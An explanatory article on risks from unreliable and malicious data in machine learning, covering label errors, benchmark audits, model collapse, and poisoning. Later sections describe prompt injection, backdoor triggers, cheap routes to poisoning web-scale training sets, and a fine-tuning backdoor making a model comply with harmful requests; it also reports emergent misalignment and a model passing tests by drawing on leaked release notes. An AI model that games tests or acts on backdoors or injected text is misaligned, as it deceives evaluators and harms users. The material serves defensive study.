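# Risks from untrustworthy inputs and outputs in machine learning systems, and how they are managed

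## What makes an input or an output untrustworthy

Machine learning is a method of building software from examples. Developers collect data that show the behaviour they want, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until it reproduces that behaviour closely enough. Hospitals use such models to read scans, banks use them to spot fraud, and the general public uses language models, which produce text, to draft letters and write code. Machine learning depends much more than ordinary software does on data that nobody has fully checked. Developers train the model on unchecked data, strangers supply more once it is in use, and its outputs can be wrong without looking wrong.

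Two engineering traditions deal with such failures. Dependability engineering began with accidental failures of hardware and software, and computer security began with deliberate attacks on them. Both apply to machine learning, and using one tradition's terms for the other's problems causes much confusion.

### Behaviour from examples

It is very hard for a programmer to write down rules for diagnosing an X-ray. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) describes an alternative, which is to gather a large database of scans with the decisions doctors made on them and optimise a system to approximate those decisions. The system starts as a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is a search for good settings. The algorithm runs a scan through the model, compares the output with the doctor's decision, and shifts the parameters slightly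 in the direction that reduces the discrepancy. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. Developers then fix the parameters and apply the model to scans that no doctor has read, a period of use called run time.

No one in the procedure states what a diseased lung looks like. The examples take the place of the written specification in ordinary software, so a model can faithfully reproduce a mistake in them. A reviewer could not find that mistake by reading the code.

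Examples are also a limited sample, which can mislead. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares training to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If 500 poor archers each have a 1% chance of hitting the bull's eye, the chance that at least one hits it is above 99%, and that archer may well be chosen over a good one. Candidate models can fit their training data by similar luck, so developers hold back part of the data, the test set, and measure the finished model on that.

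### The same-distribution assumption

The usual performance guarantee is that a model that does well on the test set should also do well on new cases. This guarantee assumes that training examples and later cases are independent samples from the same unknown distribution, a condition that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes as crucial to statistical learning theory. A distribution describes which cases occur, how often, and with which correct answers. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the example of records of patients from the same demographic, collected in the same hospital under the same protocol, which may count as coming from one distribution.

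A test can give a strong guarantee about a model's error rate on data from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose developers fix a model before testing it on n examples drawn independently from that distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is less than one in a thousand. The guarantee does not cover data from other distributions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, raises the question of why data from one distribution should help anyone make predictions on data from another, and in general there is no reason it should.

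*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) splits the condition into two parts. The mix of inputs must stay the same, and so must the relation between an input and its correct answer. A change in the mix alone can greatly increase the error rate. In an invented example, a model misreads 1% of the scans from a hospital's fixed machines and 30% of those from its portable ones. If 5% of the scans in the test set are portable, the measured error rate is 2.45%. If the hospital then buys more portable machines and half of all scans come from them, the error rate rises to 15.5%, even though the model is unchanged. The relation between input and answer changes when, for example, doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so that the same scan now has a different correct answer.

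How much this matters depends on the application. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, accepts that the condition holds for many successful uses, including machine translation and the game of Go. Scardapane says that the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar cases becomes less clear as training sets grow, and that large models often handle tasks that their training data did not explicitly include. This improves accuracy but does not extend the guarantee, which still covers only the distribution the test data came from.

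Papernot's more troubling case is an input that belongs to none of the model's categories. He imagines an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk, and then receives the records of someone who is nearsighted. The model must still choose one of the three. Even a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would do this, because no step checks the input first. Papernot says people expect correct predictions on inputs whose integrity no one has verified. He argues that adversaries will look for such inputs once money or security is at stake.

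### Untrusted, unreliable, malicious

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as "accepted dependence". The definition is useful because it separates an operator's decision to trust something from whether that thing deserves trust.

Data are *untrusted* if they come from a source that the system's operator neither controls nor has verified, whatever the quality of their content. A source or a model is *unreliable* if it is wrong often enough to matter for the use at hand, whether or not anyone intends the errors. Judging this requires measuring how often it is wrong. An input or output is *malicious* if someone means it to cause harm.

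Data can be unreliable without being untrusted or malicious. For example, a hospital might train a model on its own archive of scans, which its own radiologists labelled and its own staff kept. The archive has full provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where the data came from and what happened to them. But the radiologists were in a hurry and got one label in twenty wrong, so the data may well be unreliable for diagnosis. The usual security measures, such as checking signatures and access logs, will not find these errors, because nobody tampered with the data. To find them, someone has to reread a sample of the scans.

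Avižienis and colleagues would class the radiologists' slips as nondeliberate, nonmalicious faults. If the hospital knowingly uses billing codes as labels because a second reading costs too much, they would class that fault as deliberate but nonmalicious. Such decisions generally result from trade-offs over cost or performance, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has failed.

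A hostile website can contain true statements. For example, a fraudster might set up a page for a real company that lists its correct address and tax number next to his own bank account. The address is true, but the source is untrusted and the purpose is malicious, because the true details are there to make the false one believable. A filter for false statements will correctly pass the address, but the address should not raise confidence in the rest of the page. An operator can still use the address after confirming it in a public register, because the confirmation comes from a separate source.

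A correct answer reached for a bad reason is harder to classify. Suppose the scanner in the ward that treats a lung disease prints its name in the corner of each image, and a model uses that name to identify the disease in nearly every test scan. The model is reliable at this hospital by the definition above, and a test set from the same hospital will confirm it because those scans also carry the name. But the model will lose its accuracy when the scanner moves to another ward. Reliability therefore holds only under certain conditions, and a record of right answers is weak evidence of reliability under any others. Avižienis and colleagues cite an older definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that can *justifiably* be trusted, which requires more than a good record. The model doesn't meet this definition even while all its answers are right.

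### An invented example: the invoice assistant

A single system can have all of these problems. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturing company installs a language-model assistant that reads suppliers' invoices from an email inbox. The assistant extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, compares them with the company's purchase orders and supplier records, and queues a payment for a clerk to release. It also saves the details of each invoice for later comparison, and every quarter the developers train it further on the accumulated files. The assistant counts as an agent because software carries out the model's outputs as actions.

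Training data, run-time inputs and outputs can each be untrustworthy. The training data may contain invoices that an employee keyed in wrongly, or examples that someone planted to change the model's behaviour, which is data poisoning. Anyone who has the e-mail address can send run-time inputs. Some will be bad scans, some will have a layout that was not in the training data, and one may contain text that the model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as data, which is prompt injection. Even when the inputs are good, the outputs may be wrong. The model may swap two digits in an account number, or present a purchase order number that does not exist as fact, which is hallucination. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals to its users from failures that it does not, and an invented order number in the correct format is an unsignalled failure.

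Designers most easily overlook outputs that the system later reuses as inputs. Suppose the assistant misreads an account number in March and saves it to the supplier's record. In April it misreads the number the same way, compares it with the record and finds a match, so the check confirms the error instead of catching it. If the March file also goes into the quarterly training data, the error becomes an example of correct behaviour.

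Security engineers deal with such passages by drawing trust boundaries. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Validation lets data cross safely. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists typical boundaries, such as those between the public internet and a private network or between separate processes on one machine. The invoice assistant needs at least four: between the inbox and the model, between the model and the payment queue, between the model and the supplier records, and between the saved files and the training set. Mistakes at the last boundary are hard to undo, because deleting a bad record after the model has trained on it does not remove its effect. Exact removal requires retraining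 from the beginning or from an earlier saved state.

A program that mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure commits what MITRE calls a "trust boundary violation". Programmers then lose track of which data has been checked. Language models fit this description closely, since by design they receive a company's standing instructions and a stranger's e-mail as one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the security holes in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. An assistant's designers can separate trusted from untrusted text before it reaches the model, but they cannot count on the model to keep the two apart afterwards.

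### Names for deliberate attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes that work by Vassilev and colleagues, under the number AI 100-2e2025, as a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they take place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it misperform in the attacker's interest (an integrity violation), to extract private information, and, for systems that generate content, to get round the owner's restrictions on use. The main names are these:

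| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of part of the training data | A model that fails generally or on chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Control of training data and of later inputs | Wrong outputs when a planted trigger is present |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | Control of the model's parameters | A model with altered behaviour |
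| Evasion | Use | Control of an input, or the ability to query the model | An adversarial example: an altered input that the model gets wrong |
| Direct prompting | Use | The ability to query the model | Output that the owner meant to prevent |
| Indirect prompt injection | Use | Control of a document or web page that the model will read | A model that acts on the attacker's text |
| Model extraction, membership inference | Use | The ability to query the model | Information about the model or its training data |

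For the invoice assistant, the most informative column is the one on what the attacker needs. An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection with only an e-mail, without access to the company's computers. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker knows, calling an attack white-box if he has full knowledge of the system and black-box if he has little or none. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and analyse white-box attacks mainly to see how a system and its defences stand up to the worst case. They acknowledge that most defences have no proof of security and that developers adopt them because they appear to work.

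The taxonomy leaves out every fault that has no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues state that flaws in design and implementation that cause failures outside adversarial use, including inaccuracy, are out of scope. The hospital's mislabelled archive, the transposed digits and the portable scanners therefore have no entry. This limit is reasonable for a work on attacks, but a company that used the taxonomy as its complete checklist would miss most everyday failures. Dependability engineers once made the opposite mistake. Avižienis and colleagues recall that their field considered only nonmalicious faults before it realised that these were just part of the problem.

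### Why the same error rate can be acceptable or not

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the institute is now revising, defines the risk of an event as a combination of its probability and the size of its consequences, or in the simplest version, the product of the two. An error rate measures only the probability. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) illustrates how consequences differ by comparing an image classifier that helps to diagnose melanoma with one that identifies Lego bricks. It also describes a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring system whose mistakes matter little on ungraded homework, though a small mistake on a national exam can keep a student out of a university.

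Let b be the benefit of a correct output, c the loss from a wrong one, and p the share of outputs that are wrong. On average, the system is worth having if (1 − p)·b exceeds p·c, that is, if p is below b/(b + c). For a film recommender, b is a good evening and c is a dull one. These are about the same size, so the recommender can be wrong nearly half the time and still be useful, and the viewer can always ignore it. Suppose that the invoice assistant saves €3 of a clerk's time per invoice, and that a payment to the wrong account loses €4,000 if the clerk fails to notice it. The limit is then about 0.075%, or one wrong payment in about 1,330. At an error rate of 1%, a thousand invoices save €2,970 and lose €40,000.

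Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. Engineers then set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity, but no general rule determines these maximums. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, but it does not prescribe a risk tolerance because that depends on the context and the use. For example, a company might sensibly accept a higher error rate on invoices under €50 than on larger ones.

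An average also applies only to inputs like those it was measured on. The 1% would come from a test on past invoices, nearly all of them honest. A fraudster who finds one wording that works on the assistant can send it again from another address, for the largest amount the clerk is likely to release. For those messages the error rate may be close to 100%.

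## Faulty training and test data without an attacker

Most faults in data come from people doing ordinary work with too little time or money. A label is wrong when the answer recorded with an example is incorrect, like the one label in twenty that the hurried radiologists got wrong. A sample is unrepresentative when its mix of cases differs from the mix the system will meet, like the hospital's test set with its few portable scans. A correlation is misleading when an incidental feature, such as the scanner's name in the corner of the image, is associated with the answer in the collected data but not elsewhere. Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test items or their answers get into the training data. It doesn't necessarily make the model worse, but the model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, so the score no longer measures performance on new cases.

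### Whether more data washes errors out

Collecting more examples is a common response to worries about data quality, and it largely works when the mistakes are random, because they average out. Suppose a labeller marking scans as diseased or healthy presses the wrong key with probability r, whatever the scan looks like. Among scans of a certain appearance, let p be the share that really show disease. The share labelled as diseased is then p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, or r + (1 − 2r)p. If r is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when p does, so a model with enough examples learns to give the same answers as it would have from perfect labels. The errors scale the signal by 1 − 2r, however, so the model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. That is about a quarter more data when 5% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as much when 40% are.

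The argument fails when the mistakes depend on what is in the scan. If the radiologists all trained from the same outdated textbook and call an early stage of the disease healthy four times out of five, the majority label for those scans is wrong, and adding a million more scans labelled the same way only reinforces the mistake. The same distinction between random and systematic error applies to any average of n measurements. If the measurements have a constant bias b and independent random errors of variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, and a larger n reduces only the second term. Unrepresentative samples and misleading correlations act like b. For example, collecting more scans from the same fixed machines does not make up for a lack of scans from portable ones.

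Many real label errors lie between these extremes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. If people label one tiger in ten as a cheetah but never label a cheetah as a tiger, most clear pictures of tigers will still have the right label. But among blurred pictures that show a tiger 52% of the time and a cheetah otherwise, only 46.8% will be labelled "tiger", so the model will learn to answer "cheetah" for them, however many it receives.

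### Label errors in test sets

Random label errors in a test set do not average out. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, its true error rate is e, and a share r of the test labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The measured error rate then tends towards e + r − 2er. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that misreads 1% of scans will appear to misread 5.9%, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of this inflated rate. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it now limits the error in the estimate of how often the model disagrees with the labels. The invoice assistant had to make fewer than one wrong payment in about 1,330, which nobody can verify with a test set in which one label in a hundred is wrong.

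Systematic errors can instead make a model's measured accuracy too high. If the same people labelled the training and test sets, a model that has learned their mistakes is marked correct for repeating them.

Northcutt and colleagues measured how common such errors were in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They found candidates with a method called confident learning, which works in four steps:

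1. Train a model so that it assigns probabilities to the possible labels of each example without having seen that example's own label in training.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each recorded label, for instance how often tigers carry the label "cheetah".
3. Add up the estimated share of mismatches to get the number of wrong labels in the set.
4. Rank the examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the probability of the best alternative, and flag that number of examples from the bottom of the ranking.

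Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule, which gave an estimated error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels were counted as wrong. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the method had not flagged.

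Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image set. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones, because they reproduced more of the systematic labelling mistakes. So on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small model ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rises by 6%. A company whose data are noisier than ImageNet could easily pick the worse model if it trusted the test scores.

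### The audits of 2026

These test sets date from a time when the tasks were simple enough for a casual worker to check. Benchmarks, the public tests that researchers use to compare models, have since become much harder, which makes it harder to write a correct answer key. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The old key had marked correct answers wrong. After the correction, scores rose across the board while rankings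 stayed similar, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported.

Benchmarks that grade computer programs by running tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must repair a real fault in publicly available software. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

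The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were audited because a model kept failing them. Those faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the unaudited tasks may have flaws too. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score had recently risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Much of the apparent limit on the models' ability may therefore have come from faulty tasks. Faulty items distort the results of any benchmark more as models improve. If 2% of items are faulty, their effect is negligible when models fail half the test, but they account for most failures when models fail 3% of it.

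OpenAI also found leakage. It had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over up to 15 turns, and each could reproduce the official repair, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. A model that has seen the answer can pass a broken test. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible as written. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes, which contained a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out.

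OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and a panel of human engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others checked so little that incomplete ones passed. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed a good number of broken ones.

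Overly strict tests and wrong answer keys lower a score, while weak tests and leakage raise it, and the published score does not show the size of each effect. The FrontierMath and ImageNet corrections suggest that these errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute scores, because a bad answer key hurts most models about equally. Leakage is an exception, since one developer may have trained on more of the test than another. But absolute scores matter when judging whether a system is reliable enough for some use. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety as well as marketing. In safety decisions, a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high, because it can hide a dangerous capability.

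### Training on model-generated data

The web now contains a great deal of text written by models, and developers who collect training data from the web collect that text too. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. The models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to that data.

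A model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance, is enough to show the mechanism. Draw n = 100 numbers from a normal distribution (also called a Gaussian) with mean μ and variance σ². Fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and repeat. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. For any sample,

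Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The last term's is σ², because the average of n independent draws has variance σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/n)σ², or 0.99σ². Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The mean also drifts, typically ending about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began.

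Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends at 75% of its starting value. The average over many runs stays constant because the variance becomes very large in a few of them while shrinking in nearly all the others.

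Rare cases disappear because random samples often miss them. A disease that affects one patient in 2,000 is missing from a random sample of 1,000 records about 61% of the time. A model that exactly reproduces a sample without the disease gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation trained only on that model's output can recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each new generation of the model on a dataset of the same size generated by the previous one. Performance on real text declined over the generations, although the models still learned part of the task. The decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

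Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this design throws the old data away, while on the real internet new text joins the old. They compared the two policies in a sequence of linear regressions, each fitted to data that carried fresh random noise. If E is the error of the first model, replacing the data gives an error of nE at generation n. Keeping all the data gives

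E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The noise from generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². After 100 generations the error is 100 times the original under replacement and about 1.63 times under accumulation.

Their experiments mostly agreed. Language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, got worse with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed as good or improved when it was added to the earlier data. Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still degraded, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone did not explain the difference. Image models were a partial exception, because their error rose slowly even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real photographs, and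 the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, and keeping the real data does prevent that in their setting. Shumailov and colleagues also mean the loss of rare cases, and the missing glasses suggest that some of this can happen while the total error stays bounded. A model with bounded error can also be worse overall. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, as expected from the factor of 1.64. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work in which a regular supply of new real data prevents collapse, and examines how much data is needed.

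The regression result also depends on fresh, independent noise in each generation. The invoice assistant does not meet that condition, because it misreads the same account number in the same way every month. Keeping the original invoices in its training set would limit the random drift but would not average out the repeated mistake.

### Harmless or narrow data with broad effects

Close inspection of the data would reveal the faults described so far. Two recent findings involve fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In both, the dataset's effect on the model went well beyond its apparent content.

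Cloud and colleagues reported the first in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model that never received the instruction trains on the remaining answers, and afterwards sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

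Nief and colleagues found that the effect occurs in open models but is fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original parameters and learning a small correction to them, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also varied with LoRA's "rank", which limits how complex the correction can be. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The rank-32 student reached 50.4% with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

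Their title calls the phenomenon an artifact, and the evidence for that is good in the open models they tested. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may or may not have the same cause. Either way, no one reading the numbers would have noticed anything wrong. The dependence on prompts also matters for testing, because a test that uses a different system prompt from the one in use could miss the change almost entirely.

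The second finding is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. Here someone reading the training data can see that it is bad but would expect the damage to stay within programming. No attacker is necessary, because a software company could unintentionally include many security holes when fine-tuning a model on its own old code.

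Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varied considerably between test questions, so a short list of questions could miss it. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would go badly. Changing the learning schedule did not help much. They found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one job therefore has reason to test it on unrelated ones.

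### Finding honest faults

Confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels, often cuts the number of examples that people must review by as much as 90%, according to Northcutt and colleagues. Reviewers are still needed because about half of the labels it flagged were correct. One false alarm was a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit, a rare but valid example of its class. The method also assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the true class. If radiologists consistently mislabel one recognisable kind of scan, the model learns to reproduce their mistake. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so the method does not flag them.

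Documentation can expose some of the faults that this method misses. A dataset's documentation records who collected the data, when and from whom, what they left out, who labelled the examples, under what instructions, and how often two labellers agreed. For the hospital's archive, it would show that only 5% of scans came from portable machines and that one ward used a single scanner. It should also record which examples a model generated, and which model that was. Without this record, nobody can separate real data from synthetic data or trace an odd preference back to a teacher model. Documentation depends on its writer being honest, so deliberate corruption requires other checks.

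Once developers have recorded such groups, they can measure the error rate in each one. The hospital's overall error rate was 2.45%, but its rate on portable scans was 30%. Estimates for small groups are less precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test set of 10,000 scans estimates the overall rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, while the 500 portable scans in it estimate their own rate only to within 6.1 points, which is still precise enough to detect a rate of 30%. If a team tests 40 groups of this size and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, the margin for each group widens to 8.6 points.

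The data may contain no examples of some combinations. To tell whether its model recognises the lung disease or the scanner's name, the hospital needs scans of diseased lungs from another machine. It is easier to blank out the corner of each image, where the name appears, and test again, but only someone who already suspects the name would think of doing this.

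## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a training set to make the model fail in ways he chooses. Unlike accidental errors in the data, these examples can be designed to cause failures on inputs that ordinary tests don't cover. For years, researchers measured poisoning by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. Large models looked fairly safe by this measure, because even a small percentage of a huge training set is more than most attackers could supply. Experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on the assumption that an attack's success depends on this percentage.

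### Goals and access

In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the whole model to perform badly. The attacker needs a way to add data to the training set, and generally has to add a lot, because the good examples dilute the bad ones. A rival of the manufacturing company might fill the invoice assistant's inbox with garbled invoices before the quarterly training. The developers would probably notice, since the new model would do badly on any reasonable test set, and they could go back to the old one.

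Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers for a few chosen inputs or on one subject. A fraudster might send a series of invoices that combine a real supplier's name with his own account number. If the model learns the association, it will give his account number when it processes the supplier's next invoice, so he needs no access at run time. Such attacks can require very few planted examples. If a simple classifier copies the majority label of the five training examples most similar to the input, three planted examples that share a label and closely resemble the chosen input determine its label, however large the rest of the training set is.

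Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in an invoice's footer. The attacker needs to influence the training data and, unless the trigger would appear in later inputs anyway, to insert it into one. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so it gets a normal score on a test set that lacks it.

These attackers control only data. Someone who runs the training or supplies the finished model can do much more. An attacker can also plant false entries in the notes that an agent keeps between tasks, which requires no training.

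### How strangers' data gets in

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could place examples in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do this. The largest image datasets of the time were distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and users downloaded the pictures from those addresses. If a domain name lapses, whoever buys it can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The paper estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million.

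Some training datasets are distributed as lists of links to pictures, so someone who buys a lapsed domain on a list can change what later downloaders receive. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a test in which researchers bought some of these domains, served no pictures and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing the captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

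Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when the archiving program reached it, so an edit made just before then can stay in the training data after volunteers have reverted it. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image lists for signs that anyone had exploited lapsed domains. They found one domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was using it to serve advertisements.

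An attacker can also write on pages that he doesn't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated this without posting on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the open-source tools that prepared Dolma 3, a public training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The tool that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750. The true figure could well be lower, since the simulation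 left out the spam protection that many sites run, and other developers filter differently.

### Count or share

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text called a corpus. In post-training, developers use much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, they would need 260 million tokens, or roughly 200 million words, and twice that for a corpus twice as large.

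In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the requirement grows in this way. They pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

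Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was nearly the same for both models, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than 20.

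The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in their other tests. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

In the pre-training experiments, models learned to produce nonsense after a secret phrase, which does little harm. Souly and colleagues picked this behaviour because they could measure it without any post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Further clean pre-training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

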